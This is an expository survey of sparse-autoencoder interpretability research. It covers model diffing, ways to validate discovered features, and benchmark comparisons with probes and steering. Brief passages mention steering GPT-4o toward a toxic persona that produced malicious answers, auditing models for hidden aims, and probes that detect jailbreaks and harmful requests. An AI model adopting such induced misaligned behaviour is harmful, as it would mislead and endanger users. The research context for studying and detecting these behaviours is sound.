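In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) trained a new dictionary for each pair of models they compared, rather than using one from a general-purpose reader. They used it to find the contexts in which one model predicts words better than the other. Perplexity, the usual measure, gives a single number for a whole collection, so it can't show, for example, that a model is worse overall but better at dialogue.

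For each word in a collection of about 80 million words, they combined an embedding of the word in its context with the probabilities that the two models gave it:

$$x_w = (e_w,\; p_{w,1},\; p_{w,2})$$

The embedding $e_w$ has 768 numbers, so the two probabilities would normally have almost no effect on what the dictionary learns. Tjuatja and Neubig scaled the probabilities to make up 70% of the vector's total size. At higher percentages, features tended to group words that had similar probabilities but nothing else in common.

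The researchers trained a dictionary of 3,000 features on these vectors. They kept the features for which the median difference between the models' probabilities was more than 0.1, or for which one model's probability was typically at least 2.7 times the other's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the descriptions, and the researchers corrected or discarded bad ones.

In one comparison, the chat version of Llama 2 7B had much worse perplexity than the base model, 13.9 against 9.9, but predicted words better on 17 of the 26 remaining features. These included "were" after "if you", and exclamation marks after emotional statements. Comparing Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of the same size produced the most features, even though their perplexity was almost equal. Many of these features concerned tabs, spaces and quotation marks.

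Counting features overstates the number of differences because some features are nearly identical. The smaller OLMo model beat the larger one on five features, but four of them describe the same references to illustrations in HTML files.

Tjuatja and Neubig then checked whether such differences also appear in text the models generate freely. They chose eight strings, such as tabs and "https", and generated 500 texts with each of the two 13B models. Six strings were significantly more common in the expected model's texts at the usual threshold of 0.05, but only three would remain significant after correcting for eight tests. One of the two strings without a significant difference was "morrow", from the old spelling "to-morrow". It didn't occur in these texts, but in a larger sample it appeared 20 times in Llama's texts and never in OLMo's.

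Retraining the dictionary from a different random starting point produced a partly different set of features. The researchers suggest combining the results of several runs. They judged the features mostly by reading them and don't report a comparison with clustering, which earlier studies had used to find the kinds of input on which a model does badly. The results therefore show that a dictionary can find differences that perplexity hides, but not that it finds more of them than clustering would.

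## Checking that a discovered feature is real

Reading the texts on which a feature fires, as Tjuatja and Neubig mostly did, isn't enough to show that the feature is real. A feature can look like a discovery even though its description is wrong, its link to the outcome is a coincidence, it appears in only one run, or it reflects the text and nothing the model learned. Each error has its own check, and it makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work.

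### Testing the description on new texts

Detection scoring, which Paulo and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether a description matches its feature. A language model uses the description to predict which texts make the feature fire, and the score is the share of correct predictions. In a related test called fuzzing, the language model judges whether the feature fires on marked tokens in each text.

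A feature's description should be scored on new texts, because the examples used to write it may share something by accident. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, set aside 10% to 20% of the texts for scoring in three applications to economics. Carlson also recommends writing new descriptions from the researcher's own collection, because the descriptions published with a dictionary come from other text and often fit the new collection poorly.

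Precision and recall show what kind of mistake a description makes, since one that is too broad lowers precision and one that is too narrow lowers recall. For example, if a feature fires on phrases like "don't stop", the description "the word *stop*" is too broad. In a test set with 100 texts on which the feature fires and 100 on which it doesn't, the description might match all of the first group and 30 of the second, which mention things like a bus stop. Recall is then 100%, but precision is 100/130, or 77%. If another feature fires on all negative commands, the description "the phrase *don't stop*" is too narrow. If it matches 40 of the 100 active texts and none of the others, precision is 100% and recall is 40%.

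The score depends heavily on which inactive texts are chosen. In the first example, the language model judges 85% of the texts correctly. If the inactive texts were random and only one of them contained "stop", it would judge 99.5% correctly, and nobody would notice that the description was too broad.

Accuracy can also mislead when a feature is rare. Carlson measures it without balancing active and inactive texts, and treats a description as good if its accuracy is above 75%. But if a feature fires on 5% of texts, a description that matches no texts is 95% accurate. Carlson also defines precision and recall, which would expose this failure, but uses accuracy in the applications.

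### Correcting for the number of features

A feature with an accurate description can still stand out by chance. Suppose a researcher compares two collections of text on all 65,536 features of the dictionary that Jiang and colleagues used. At the usual 5% threshold, about 3,277 features would pass even if the collections didn't differ. The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes about 0.00000076, which keeps the chance of any false discovery to at most 5%.

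Testing many concepts can produce mostly false discoveries even when some of the concepts really differ. In Carlson's example, a researcher tests 10,000 concepts, of which 100 really differ. Even if the test detects all 100, 5% of the other 9,900 also pass, which adds 495 false discoveries. About 83% of the 595 discoveries are false.

The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary for an exploratory search, since a researcher can usually tolerate a few false leads. Carlson instead limits the probability of making $k$ or more false discoveries. With $k = 5$ and a 5% limit, the researcher can be fairly confident that no more than four of the discoveries are false.

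To find the right threshold, Carlson simulates what the search would produce if there were no real differences:

$$S^B = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \xi_i (X_i - \bar{X})$$

Here $X_i$ lists text $i$'s contribution to the measured difference for each feature, and $\bar{X}$ is the average of these lists. Each $\xi_i$ is a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero. The random multipliers cancel any real differences. They preserve the correlations between features, because all the numbers for one text get the same multiplier. The program repeats the simulation many times and records the $k$th largest result each time. The threshold is the value that this result exceeds in only 5% of simulations.

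Carlson applied the method to a survey experiment by Andre and colleagues. Some American households had read an expert's text that blamed inflation on pent-up demand after the pandemic, and the next day they explained inflation in their own words. With 758 responses and 5,420 features, the Bonferroni correction gave 97 discoveries. Carlson's method gave 106 with $k = 1$ and 162 with $k = 5$, so most of the gain came from tolerating a few errors. The discoveries included the increase in mentions of demand that Andre and colleagues had found by coding the answers by hand. Mentions of greed and of Biden taking office also increased, which the hand coding had missed.

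The guarantee holds for large samples and small $k$, and Carlson suggests a placebo test to check whether $k$ is small enough. The researcher assigns the texts to two groups at random and runs the whole search again. Any discovery must then be false, so counting the discoveries shows whether the threshold works. This test is useful for any search, including one too complicated to have a formula.

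Movva and colleagues avoided most of the multiple-testing problem by searching one part of their data and testing 20 hypotheses on another, so they only had to correct for 20 tests. Jiang and colleagues used a less strict threshold of one percentage point. With 1,000 answers per model, a gap that small can easily arise by chance. Correcting for multiple tests doesn't remove confounders, such as the procedural phrases in the speeches from Congress.

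### Training the dictionary again

Carlson argues that a researcher couldn't easily get a desired result by trying one dictionary after another, because different dictionaries tend to learn similar features. The evidence from repeated training gives less reason to be confident of this.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity. A pair counted as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the two encoder directions and between the two decoder directions. The share of features that met this threshold was 42% in dictionaries of 32,768 features for Pythia-160M and 30% in dictionaries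 of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B.

The share of features without a match falls slowly as more seeds are added. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical Pythia dictionary had no match in any of the other eight dictionaries. Overlap was higher when dictionaries were smaller, trained longer, or had fewer active features per token. Dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty were also more stable across seeds than TopK dictionaries.

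A feature that doesn't recur in a second run may still be good. One unmatched feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. Its nearest partner in the other run responded to characters inside longer words. On average, features found in more runs had better descriptions, but many found only once also scored well. So recurrence is evidence that a feature is real, but if a feature doesn't recur, the second run may just have missed it. The crosscoder runs on Llama and Qwen fit this pattern, since the CCP feature appeared in every run and the Taiwan feature in only some.

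The training runs also have to be independent. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in its public Gemma Scope collection had the same random seed, which probably makes features from neighbouring layers look more alike than they otherwise would. Brzozowski and Chung argue that "archetypal" autoencoders, which were designed to be stable, appeared stable because every run had the same starting point.

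When retraining costs too much, Brzozowski and Chung's alignment score offers a rough substitute. It is the dot product of a feature's encoder and decoder directions:

$$a_i = W^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i} \cdot W^{\mathrm{dec}}_{i}$$

A score near 1 means that strengthening the feature's direction also makes the feature fire more strongly. A score near 0 means that the direction the feature detects is mostly unrelated to the direction it writes. The score correlated at 0.65 with how closely a feature matched one in another dictionary, and at 0.32 with how well a language model could describe the feature. Aligned training fixes the score at 1 for every feature. This made the dictionaries more consistent across seeds, but the score can no longer distinguish good features from bad ones in those dictionaries.

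Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about stability. They assume that a model's representations are sums of a fixed set of basic features, and prove that larger dictionaries should recover more of these features, starting with the most common. To test this, they trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two text embedding models. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different text shared 26% to 59% of their features. For principal component analysis, the figure was at most 15% and usually near zero.

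These results are compatible with the lower figures from Paulo and Belrose. The main tests varied the dictionary size and the training text, not the seed. The 70% figure also applies to the features of a small dictionary, which should be the common ones. In the largest dictionary, by contrast, at most 4,096 of the 131,072 features, or about 3%, could have a one-to-one match in the small one. A researcher can expect a common concept to reappear after retraining, but a rare one may well disappear.

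### Comparing with random networks

A feature can pass all of these tests and still show nothing about what a model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, which left the models unable to predict text. They then had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 features from each dictionary and score the descriptions by fuzzing.

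In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the trained and random versions scored very similarly. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower. The only control that scored close to chance everywhere gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so the activations no longer showed which token the model was reading.

This explains how a random network can have "interpretable" features. It scrambles its input, but it scrambles the same word in roughly the same way each time, so a dictionary can learn a feature for that word. Heap and colleagues measured how far each feature's activity was concentrated on particular tokens, using entropy:

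$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total strength that falls on token $t$. A feature that fires only on "she" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on four tokens has an entropy of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, but stayed low in random models.

How much it matters that a feature comes from training depends on the claim. Someone searching documents can use a feature for a single word regardless, because the word is in the text. An auditor who says that a feature reveals a model's hidden aim needs to show that the feature comes from training. A random network is a weak comparison for this, and the same model before fine-tuning is a better one, as in Cywiński and colleagues' control for the user's gender.

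*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a trained model but randomized part of the dictionary. One version fixed the decoder directions at random values, and another did the same with the encoder directions. In a third, training could adjust the decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Probes limited to a few features scored 0.69 with these dictionaries and 0.72 with fully trained ones.

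However, the restricted dictionaries could still learn a lot. When the decoder is fixed, training can still change the encoder, which determines when each feature fires. The 0.8 limit also lets a decoder direction move far toward a useful one. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, as in Gemma-2-2B, a random direction $r$ is almost perpendicular to any useful direction $t$, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. But the direction $0.8r + 0.6t$ satisfies the limit and has a similarity of about 0.6 with $t$. The experiment shows that a high interpretability score doesn't prove that a dictionary has found the model's own features, but it doesn't show that trained dictionaries are no better than random ones.

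### Intervening on the model

Claims about what a model does with a feature need to be tested by intervention. Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o towards the toxic persona and it gave malicious answers, which showed that this direction can cause misalignment. Steering alone can't show that a model uses a direction when nobody is steering it, which was the problem with Llama's feature for American exceptionalism.

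Ablation is a more direct test of whether the model uses a feature. If a behaviour fades when researchers set a feature to zero, the model was relying on something along that direction for those prompts, but it may have been a different feature, because feature directions overlap. For example, if two directions of length one have a cosine similarity of 0.3, removing one feature at strength 10 also lowers the activation along the other direction by 3. An ablation may also have no effect even though the model uses the feature, because near-copies of it still carry the signal. Gadgil and colleagues suspected this in their combined dictionaries.

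Comparing the chosen feature with others helps avoid reading too much into either kind of intervention. Strong steering in almost any direction will disturb a model, so the chosen feature should have a larger effect than a random one at a similar strength. Features chosen by their descriptions met this standard in Vetter and colleagues' study.

Even precise control over a model doesn't show that the dictionary has divided the model's activations correctly. Korznikov and colleagues used a benchmark that tests whether researchers can make targeted edits through a dictionary's features. Partly random dictionaries scored 0.73 and trained ones scored 0.72.

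The way to test a claim about text is to change the text, as Jiang and colleagues did with their new prompts for Tulu-3. For Upworthy, the equivalent would be to write pairs of headlines that differ only in whether they mention surprise and show them to readers.

### Absorption and empty searches

A real feature can also fail to fire where it should. Paulo and Belrose describe a dictionary with one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The general feature may not fire on "lion" because the specific one already represents the initial L, which is called feature absorption.

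The training loss encourages combining features that occur together. Suppose that "starts with L" and "lion" have perpendicular directions of length one, and that the activation for the word "lion" contains both at strength 1. Two separate features incur an L1 penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature halfway between the two directions can produce the same activation at strength $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. TopK has no L1 penalty, but it limits the number of active features, so using one instead of two leaves room for another.

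Peng, Kleinberg and Garg explain when this should happen, using pets as an example. If a dictionary has room for only one feature about pets, it learns a general one. With room for two, it learns one for dogs and one for cats, each with some of the general direction mixed in, and no feature fires on all pets. With room for three, it can learn separate features for pets, dogs and cats. They found the same pattern with words that begin with "a". The table shows the share of words with each prefix that activated the best general feature.

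| Features in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The drop in the middle row went away when they let more features be active at once in the smaller dictionaries.

Detection scoring can make absorption look like an overly broad description. In the dictionary of 2,048, the description "words beginning with *a*" would have low precision because the feature ignores many such words. A researcher might then narrow the description, although the concept is right and the feature has gaps. Anyone who used the feature to count such words in two collections would also get the wrong totals.

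A dictionary may have no feature for a given concept. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others, and gave four types of autoencoder the correct dictionary size and sparsity. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

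The theory of atomic features also predicts that rare concepts will be missing. It guarantees that a dictionary of size $m$ recovers concept $i$ only if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of texts that contain concept $i$, the sum covers every concept outside the $m$ most common, and $C$ is a constant. If the frequencies fall off as $1/i^2$, the number of guaranteed concepts grows with the square root of $m$, so doubling that number requires a dictionary four times as large. Simulated dictionaries did much better than this minimum, but they still recovered the most common concepts first.

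Failing to find a concept is therefore poor evidence that it is absent, especially in an audit, where the hidden behaviour may be rare. A researcher can test how reliable the search is by planting examples of a similar concept and checking whether the search finds them. Jiang and colleagues' smallest dictionary recovered none of the patterns they had planted, so finding nothing with it would have been very weak evidence of absence.

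### Verifying the concept without the feature

Peng, Movva and colleagues respond to most of these problems by arguing that a researcher can verify a concept without using the feature that suggested it. For example, their final test on held-out headlines did not use the surprise feature, so the result would have been the same even if that feature had failed to appear in a second training run.

Independent verification is a good answer to instability, absorption and the random controls when the claim is about text or visible behaviour. Those problems make a feature unreliable for measurement, but the final measurement doesn't use the feature. This also applies to the copyright feature in GPT-OSS-20B, since anyone can count the model's refusals. The language model that marks the texts can make errors, so a person should check a sample of its marks.

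Researchers still need new data to check a discovered feature. If they label the same texts they searched, a coincidence in those texts will look as convincing as it did the first time. Checking features also doesn't help with concepts the dictionary missed, because those concepts have no feature to check.

An independent check is also harder to apply to claims about a model's internals. To show that a model planned a rhyme, researchers have to change something inside it, and the feature's direction is the obvious thing to change. If the concept has a name, they can still get some independence by using labelled examples of it to find a second direction to test. Soligo and colleagues' direction for misalignment, for example, supports the claim that a direction inside the model controls misalignment, but not the more specific claim that the direction represents a villain.

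## What benchmarks of known concepts measure, and what they found

Once a discovered concept has a name, researchers can label examples of it, build a probe or steering vector from them, and compare the result with the dictionary feature that suggested the concept. In 2025 several groups made this comparison on large sets of concepts, and the dictionary features usually did worse. Peng and colleagues reply that the results apply only to known concepts. Some scores also reflect how well researchers chose or described a feature, rather than what the dictionary contained.

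### Probes on 113 datasets

For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. The tasks include predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical and whether ChatGPT wrote a text. They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B and took the layer 20 activations at the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole text.

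Every method learned the concept from the same labelled examples. The ordinary probes were logistic regression and four other standard classifiers, all trained on the raw activations. For the SAE probes, the researchers kept the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the yes and no examples, then fitted a logistic regression to those features.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes help someone who just wants the best classifier. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. They did this once with only the ordinary probes and once with the SAE probes added. With up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe came first in validation on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score, so some of those 14 wins must have been luck.

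The researchers expected features to help more when the labels were poor, because a probe that uses a few meaningful features is less likely to overfit. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, varied the share of yes examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these settings. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on eight datasets whose test texts differed in kind from the training texts.

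Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes that take each feature's maximum over all the tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When some of the ordinary probes could also use all the tokens, the win rate fell to 8.7%. These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, although the paper describes a sample of 60 datasets, so each figure depends on a handful of cases. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a LessWrong post about the study, the researchers say that they had wanted SAEs to win, and that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the team found a strong baseline.

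The same thing happened when the researchers used features to look for faults in the datasets. One feature that separated AI text from human text fired mainly on punctuation, which led them to notice that the AI texts ended with a full stop more often. They then ran the ordinary probe on 2.8 million tokens of general text, and it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

### Five hundred concepts, detected and steered

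*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering at two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from published descriptions of SAE features. Supervised methods learned each concept from 144 labelled examples, half of them written by GPT-4o-mini to contain the concept. For prompting, a language model received the concept in words. The SAE method used no examples, only the feature whose description had supplied the concept. A variant used the labelled examples to choose the feature that best separated those with the concept from those without it.

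The detection test includes difficult negatives, such as texts that use a related word in a different sense. For steering, a language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept ($c$), how well it follows the instruction ($r$) and how fluent it is ($f$). The score is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but any zero rating makes the score zero. The table gives averages over the four layers.

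| Method | How it receives the concept | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | In words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuned edits to activations) | Labelled examples | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning of a few added weights) | Labelled examples | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (direction trained for both tasks) | Labelled examples | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | Labelled examples | 0.942 | 0.239 |
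| SAE feature | Its own description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labels | Labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Labelled examples | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | Labelled examples | 0.914 | – |

The 0.695 score depends as much on the description as on the feature. If a description is wrong, the feature fails to detect a concept it never represented. Using labels to choose the feature instead closes about 90% of the gap to the best method. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the published descriptions are biased towards single tokens and often miss abstract concepts.

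Word counts alone score 0.914 on the detection test, however, so a good score is weak evidence that a method has captured a concept's meaning.

Using labels to choose the SAE feature didn't improve steering. But the linear probe, though nearly the best detector, steered worse than the SAE. According to the paper's subtitle, "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". For steering, this is true of prompting, fine-tuning and the difference between averages, but not of every supervised method.

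### Which SAEBench tasks supply the concept

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) combined eight tests in *SAEBench* and ran them on more than 200 dictionaries. Six of the tests start from a concept the experimenters chose.

| Test | Concept supplied? | What the experimenters provide |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | No | General text |
| Automated interpretability | No | Texts on which the feature does and doesn't fire |
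| Sparse probing | Yes | Labels for 35 tasks, such as profession or language |
| Feature absorption | Yes | The first letter of each word |
| RAVEL | Yes | Facts about cities and Nobel laureates |
| Unlearning | Yes | Biology texts to forget and general texts to retain |
| Spurious correlation removal | Yes | Labels for the cue and the intended concept |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Yes | Labels for several classes |

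RAVEL tests whether researchers can change one fact in a model without changing related ones, for example by making the model output Japan as the country Paris is in while it still outputs French as the language Parisians speak. Targeted probe perturbation ablates the features for one class and checks whether probes for the other classes still work.

Loss recovered measures how well the model predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations:

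$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\mathrm{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\mathrm{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^*$ is its loss with reconstructions, and $H_0$ is its loss when the activations are all zero. If these are 2.0, 2.2 and 10, the score is $7.8/8 = 0.975$. Because the losses are averages over general text, a dictionary can score well and still drop information that matters for only a few texts.

The two tests without a supplied concept don't measure discovery either. Loss recovered doesn't measure individual features, and any concept that a description can predict can score well on automated interpretability, whether or not the concept answers a question.

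Karvonen and colleagues say that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the tests. They kept those tests so that the suite would cover a wide range of criteria. They also note that the supervised tests examine only a fraction of each dictionary's features, because reliable labels exist for only a few concepts.

### Google DeepMind's decision

In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving fundamental SAE research lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe the experiment behind the decision. They tried to detect harmful requests to a chat model, training probes on some datasets and jailbreaks and testing them on others.

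A linear probe on the raw activations scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. A probe that used only one feature couldn't fit even the training data. A probe that used about 20 features did nearly perfectly on familiar data but clearly worse on unfamiliar data. The team had expected the opposite, because they thought a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. However, the linear probe was so accurate that this task could not have shown much of an advantage for features.

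The team found the result disheartening but says that this result alone wouldn't have made it change direction. It also cites the negative results from Kantamneni and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and a study of unlearning by Farrell and colleagues. The team was most worried by the lack of convincing cases in which SAEs beat good baselines, which it argues shouldn't be so hard to find if SAEs were a big step forward. It concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably over-invested in them.

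The team still expected SAEs to help debug mysterious failures, and named model diffing among the topics it wanted to explore next. SAE features had also helped in this experiment. One of the best at separating harmful from harmless requests was a feature for question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed this and similar differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. Google DeepMind has since published a technical paper on Gemma Scope 2, which *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites.

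Dugan and colleagues' more recent results with AI text detectors were kinder to features on unfamiliar data, but didn't include an ordinary probe.

### Lost information and scattered concepts

The encoder computes feature strengths from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks. A probe on features can outperform an ordinary probe on the activation only if the dictionary arranges the information so that the right rule is easier to learn. With enough good labels, an ordinary probe can learn the rule without the dictionary.

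Dictionaries also discard information. Let $e$ be the reconstruction error, so that $x = \hat{x} + e$. A linear probe with weights $w$ then gives the score

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \hat{x} + w \cdot e$$

A probe given only the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ loses the last term. To measure the effect, Smith and colleagues trained one probe on raw activations and another on reconstructions. The probe trained on reconstructions scored only 0.002 lower on test data similar to its training data but 0.048 lower on dissimilar data, so the missing information mattered mainly for generalisation.

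A concept may also be spread over several features. Suppose its direction is an equal mix of four perpendicular feature directions:

$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_1 + d_2 + d_3 + d_4)$$

Each feature then has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with the concept. Steering with one of them at strength 10 moves the activation 5 units along the concept's direction and about 8.7 units at right angles to it, which can change other things about the answer. A difference between average activations can point directly along $c$. Harmful intent seems to be spread across several features in this way, since probes that used dictionary features needed at least five of them to come close to the linear probe.

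Better training might not solve this problem. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's own concepts, partly because it depends on the rules that the labellers followed. If so, a dictionary could describe the model correctly and still have no small set of features for harmful intent. Kantamneni and colleagues also say that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

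### Faults in the dictionaries themselves

Other failures come from particular dictionaries. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that detected the phrase "living room" in English texts with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, because the feature was specific to the English words rather than the idea and didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

The training text can also be a poor match for the task. Google DeepMind's original dictionaries for its chat model weren't trained on the model's chat answers. Fine-tuning them on such answers closed about half the gap to the linear probe. In AxBench, the dictionaries for the smaller Gemma model came from a version of that model without chat training, because no others were available.

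Newer designs fix some known faults. Matryoshka SAEs learn broad and narrow features together, which makes a narrow feature less likely to absorb part of a broad one. In SAEBench they did best on five of the eight tests at the usual levels of sparsity, though their reconstructions were slightly worse. But when Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from about two years of research, the newer ones were only slightly better for probing, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

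Probing scores may not depend much on whether a dictionary finds the model's own features, since Korznikov and colleagues' partly random dictionaries scored almost as well as trained ones. When a dictionary misses a direction, a supervised method can still learn it if labels are available.

### Choosing better features for steering

The weak steering scores in AxBench came partly from choosing the wrong features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which respond to certain words, from output features, which make the model produce certain words. Few features do both. One feature that fired on the word "primary" had almost no useful effect on the model's writing, and at high strength it made the model repeat "school". Another made the model write coherently about hair, although the words that activated it had no obvious connection to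 hair.

To find output features without labels, Arad and colleagues first list the 20 tokens that a feature's direction most favours. They then strengthen the feature while the model continues a neutral prompt, "In my experience," and look at the highest-ranked of those tokens:

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\mathrm{out}} = P_{\mathrm{steered}} - P_{\mathrm{original}}$$

Here $r$ is the token's rank among the $|V|$ tokens in the vocabulary, and $p$ is its probability. The hair feature scored 0.81 and the "primary" feature 0.000005. The table shows AxBench steering scores for Gemma-2-9B when Arad and colleagues kept only features that scored at least 0.1.

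| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, output features | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but their own run without the filter already beat the published scores. At layer 31, the filter accounts for only about a quarter of the total gain. Each AxBench concept belongs to one feature, so removing features appears to remove their concepts from the average, and the filter doesn't help someone who needs one of those concepts. The supervised scores cover all 500 concepts.

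Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labels instead. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users add tags such as "baseball", and looked for features whose activity predicted the tags. They kept up to 50 of the best feature-tag pairs per forum and steered Gemma-2-9B with those features. On several forums the scores were about as high as LoRA's in AxBench, though still below those for prompting.

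This shows that some features steer well, but it isn't a fair comparison with LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen tested only tags for which they had found a good feature, while LoRA's score comes from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting also did better on the tags than it had in AxBench, possibly because the tags are simpler. Because the method needs labelled posts to choose each feature, it loses the main advantage of an unsupervised dictionary.

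*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) supports the idea that concepts are spread over several features. Across several tasks, choosing features only by how strongly they correlate with the desired behaviour didn't give the best steering. Features that pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe worked about as well as the top-ranked ones, so including them could improve the selection. But finding them requires a trained probe, which needs labels.

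### What each approach costs

Labels for a single known concept are cheap. Each example in AxBench cost less than $0.00006 to generate, so 144 of them cost less than a cent. Researchers can also add a new concept later without retraining anything else.

A dictionary takes much more work at the start, because researchers have to train it and describe its features, but they can then reuse it for every concept it contains. Published dictionaries remove most of that work for a few open models. Choosing features well adds some of it back. Arad and colleagues' score requires one run of the model per feature, or about 16,000 runs for the dictionaries they used.

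Wu and colleagues also generated labelled data for 16,000 concepts and used the data to train supervised dictionaries as large as an SAE. They took the concepts from the descriptions of an SAE's features.

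## Whether these benchmarks undervalue discovery

Although the concepts in AxBench came from SAE features, an SAE's score there doesn't depend on its ability to supply concepts. Peng and colleagues argue that this is a general problem with using the negative results to judge SAEs. Their argument has three premises:

1. In the tasks where SAEs lost to simpler methods, the researcher supplies the concept. Detection, steering and unlearning all start from a named target.
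2. In the tasks where SAEs did well, the concept is the answer. Examples are finding what makes people click on headlines and finding what a model represents while it writes a poem.
3. The reasons for the losses don't apply to discovery. Reconstructions lose information, which hurts detection, and developers train language models to follow instructions, which makes prompting hard to beat at steering. Neither fact helps a probe or a prompt list concepts that nobody has named.

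They conclude that the losses don't settle whether SAEs are good at discovery, and that SAEs are "powerful tools" for it. The premises support only the first claim, which Kantamneni and colleagues also accept when they write that they can't rule out other uses for SAEs. Supporting the second would require direct comparisons with other methods that can propose concepts. The third premise also has an exception, because a dictionary with no feature for a concept can't be used to detect or discover it.

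### Planning a rhyme

One of Peng and colleagues' two main examples is Lindsey and colleagues' study of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the "rabbit" couplet. The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the SAE but learns to reproduce the outputs of later layers. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break before the second line. The model's usual second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the planned word had also shaped the words before it.

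*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that Lindsey and colleagues found planning features in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the dictionary was incomplete or the model doesn't always plan. In a separate test on 25 random poems, activating a feature for a chosen word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) then looked for planning in 23 open models without using a dictionary. They collected first lines ending in ten different rhyme sounds, subtracted the average activation for one sound from the average for another, and added the difference at a single token near the end of the first line. Most models then rhymed with the new sound about as often as they had rhymed correctly without the change, and the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. Maar and colleagues conclude that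 even models with a billion parameters plan.

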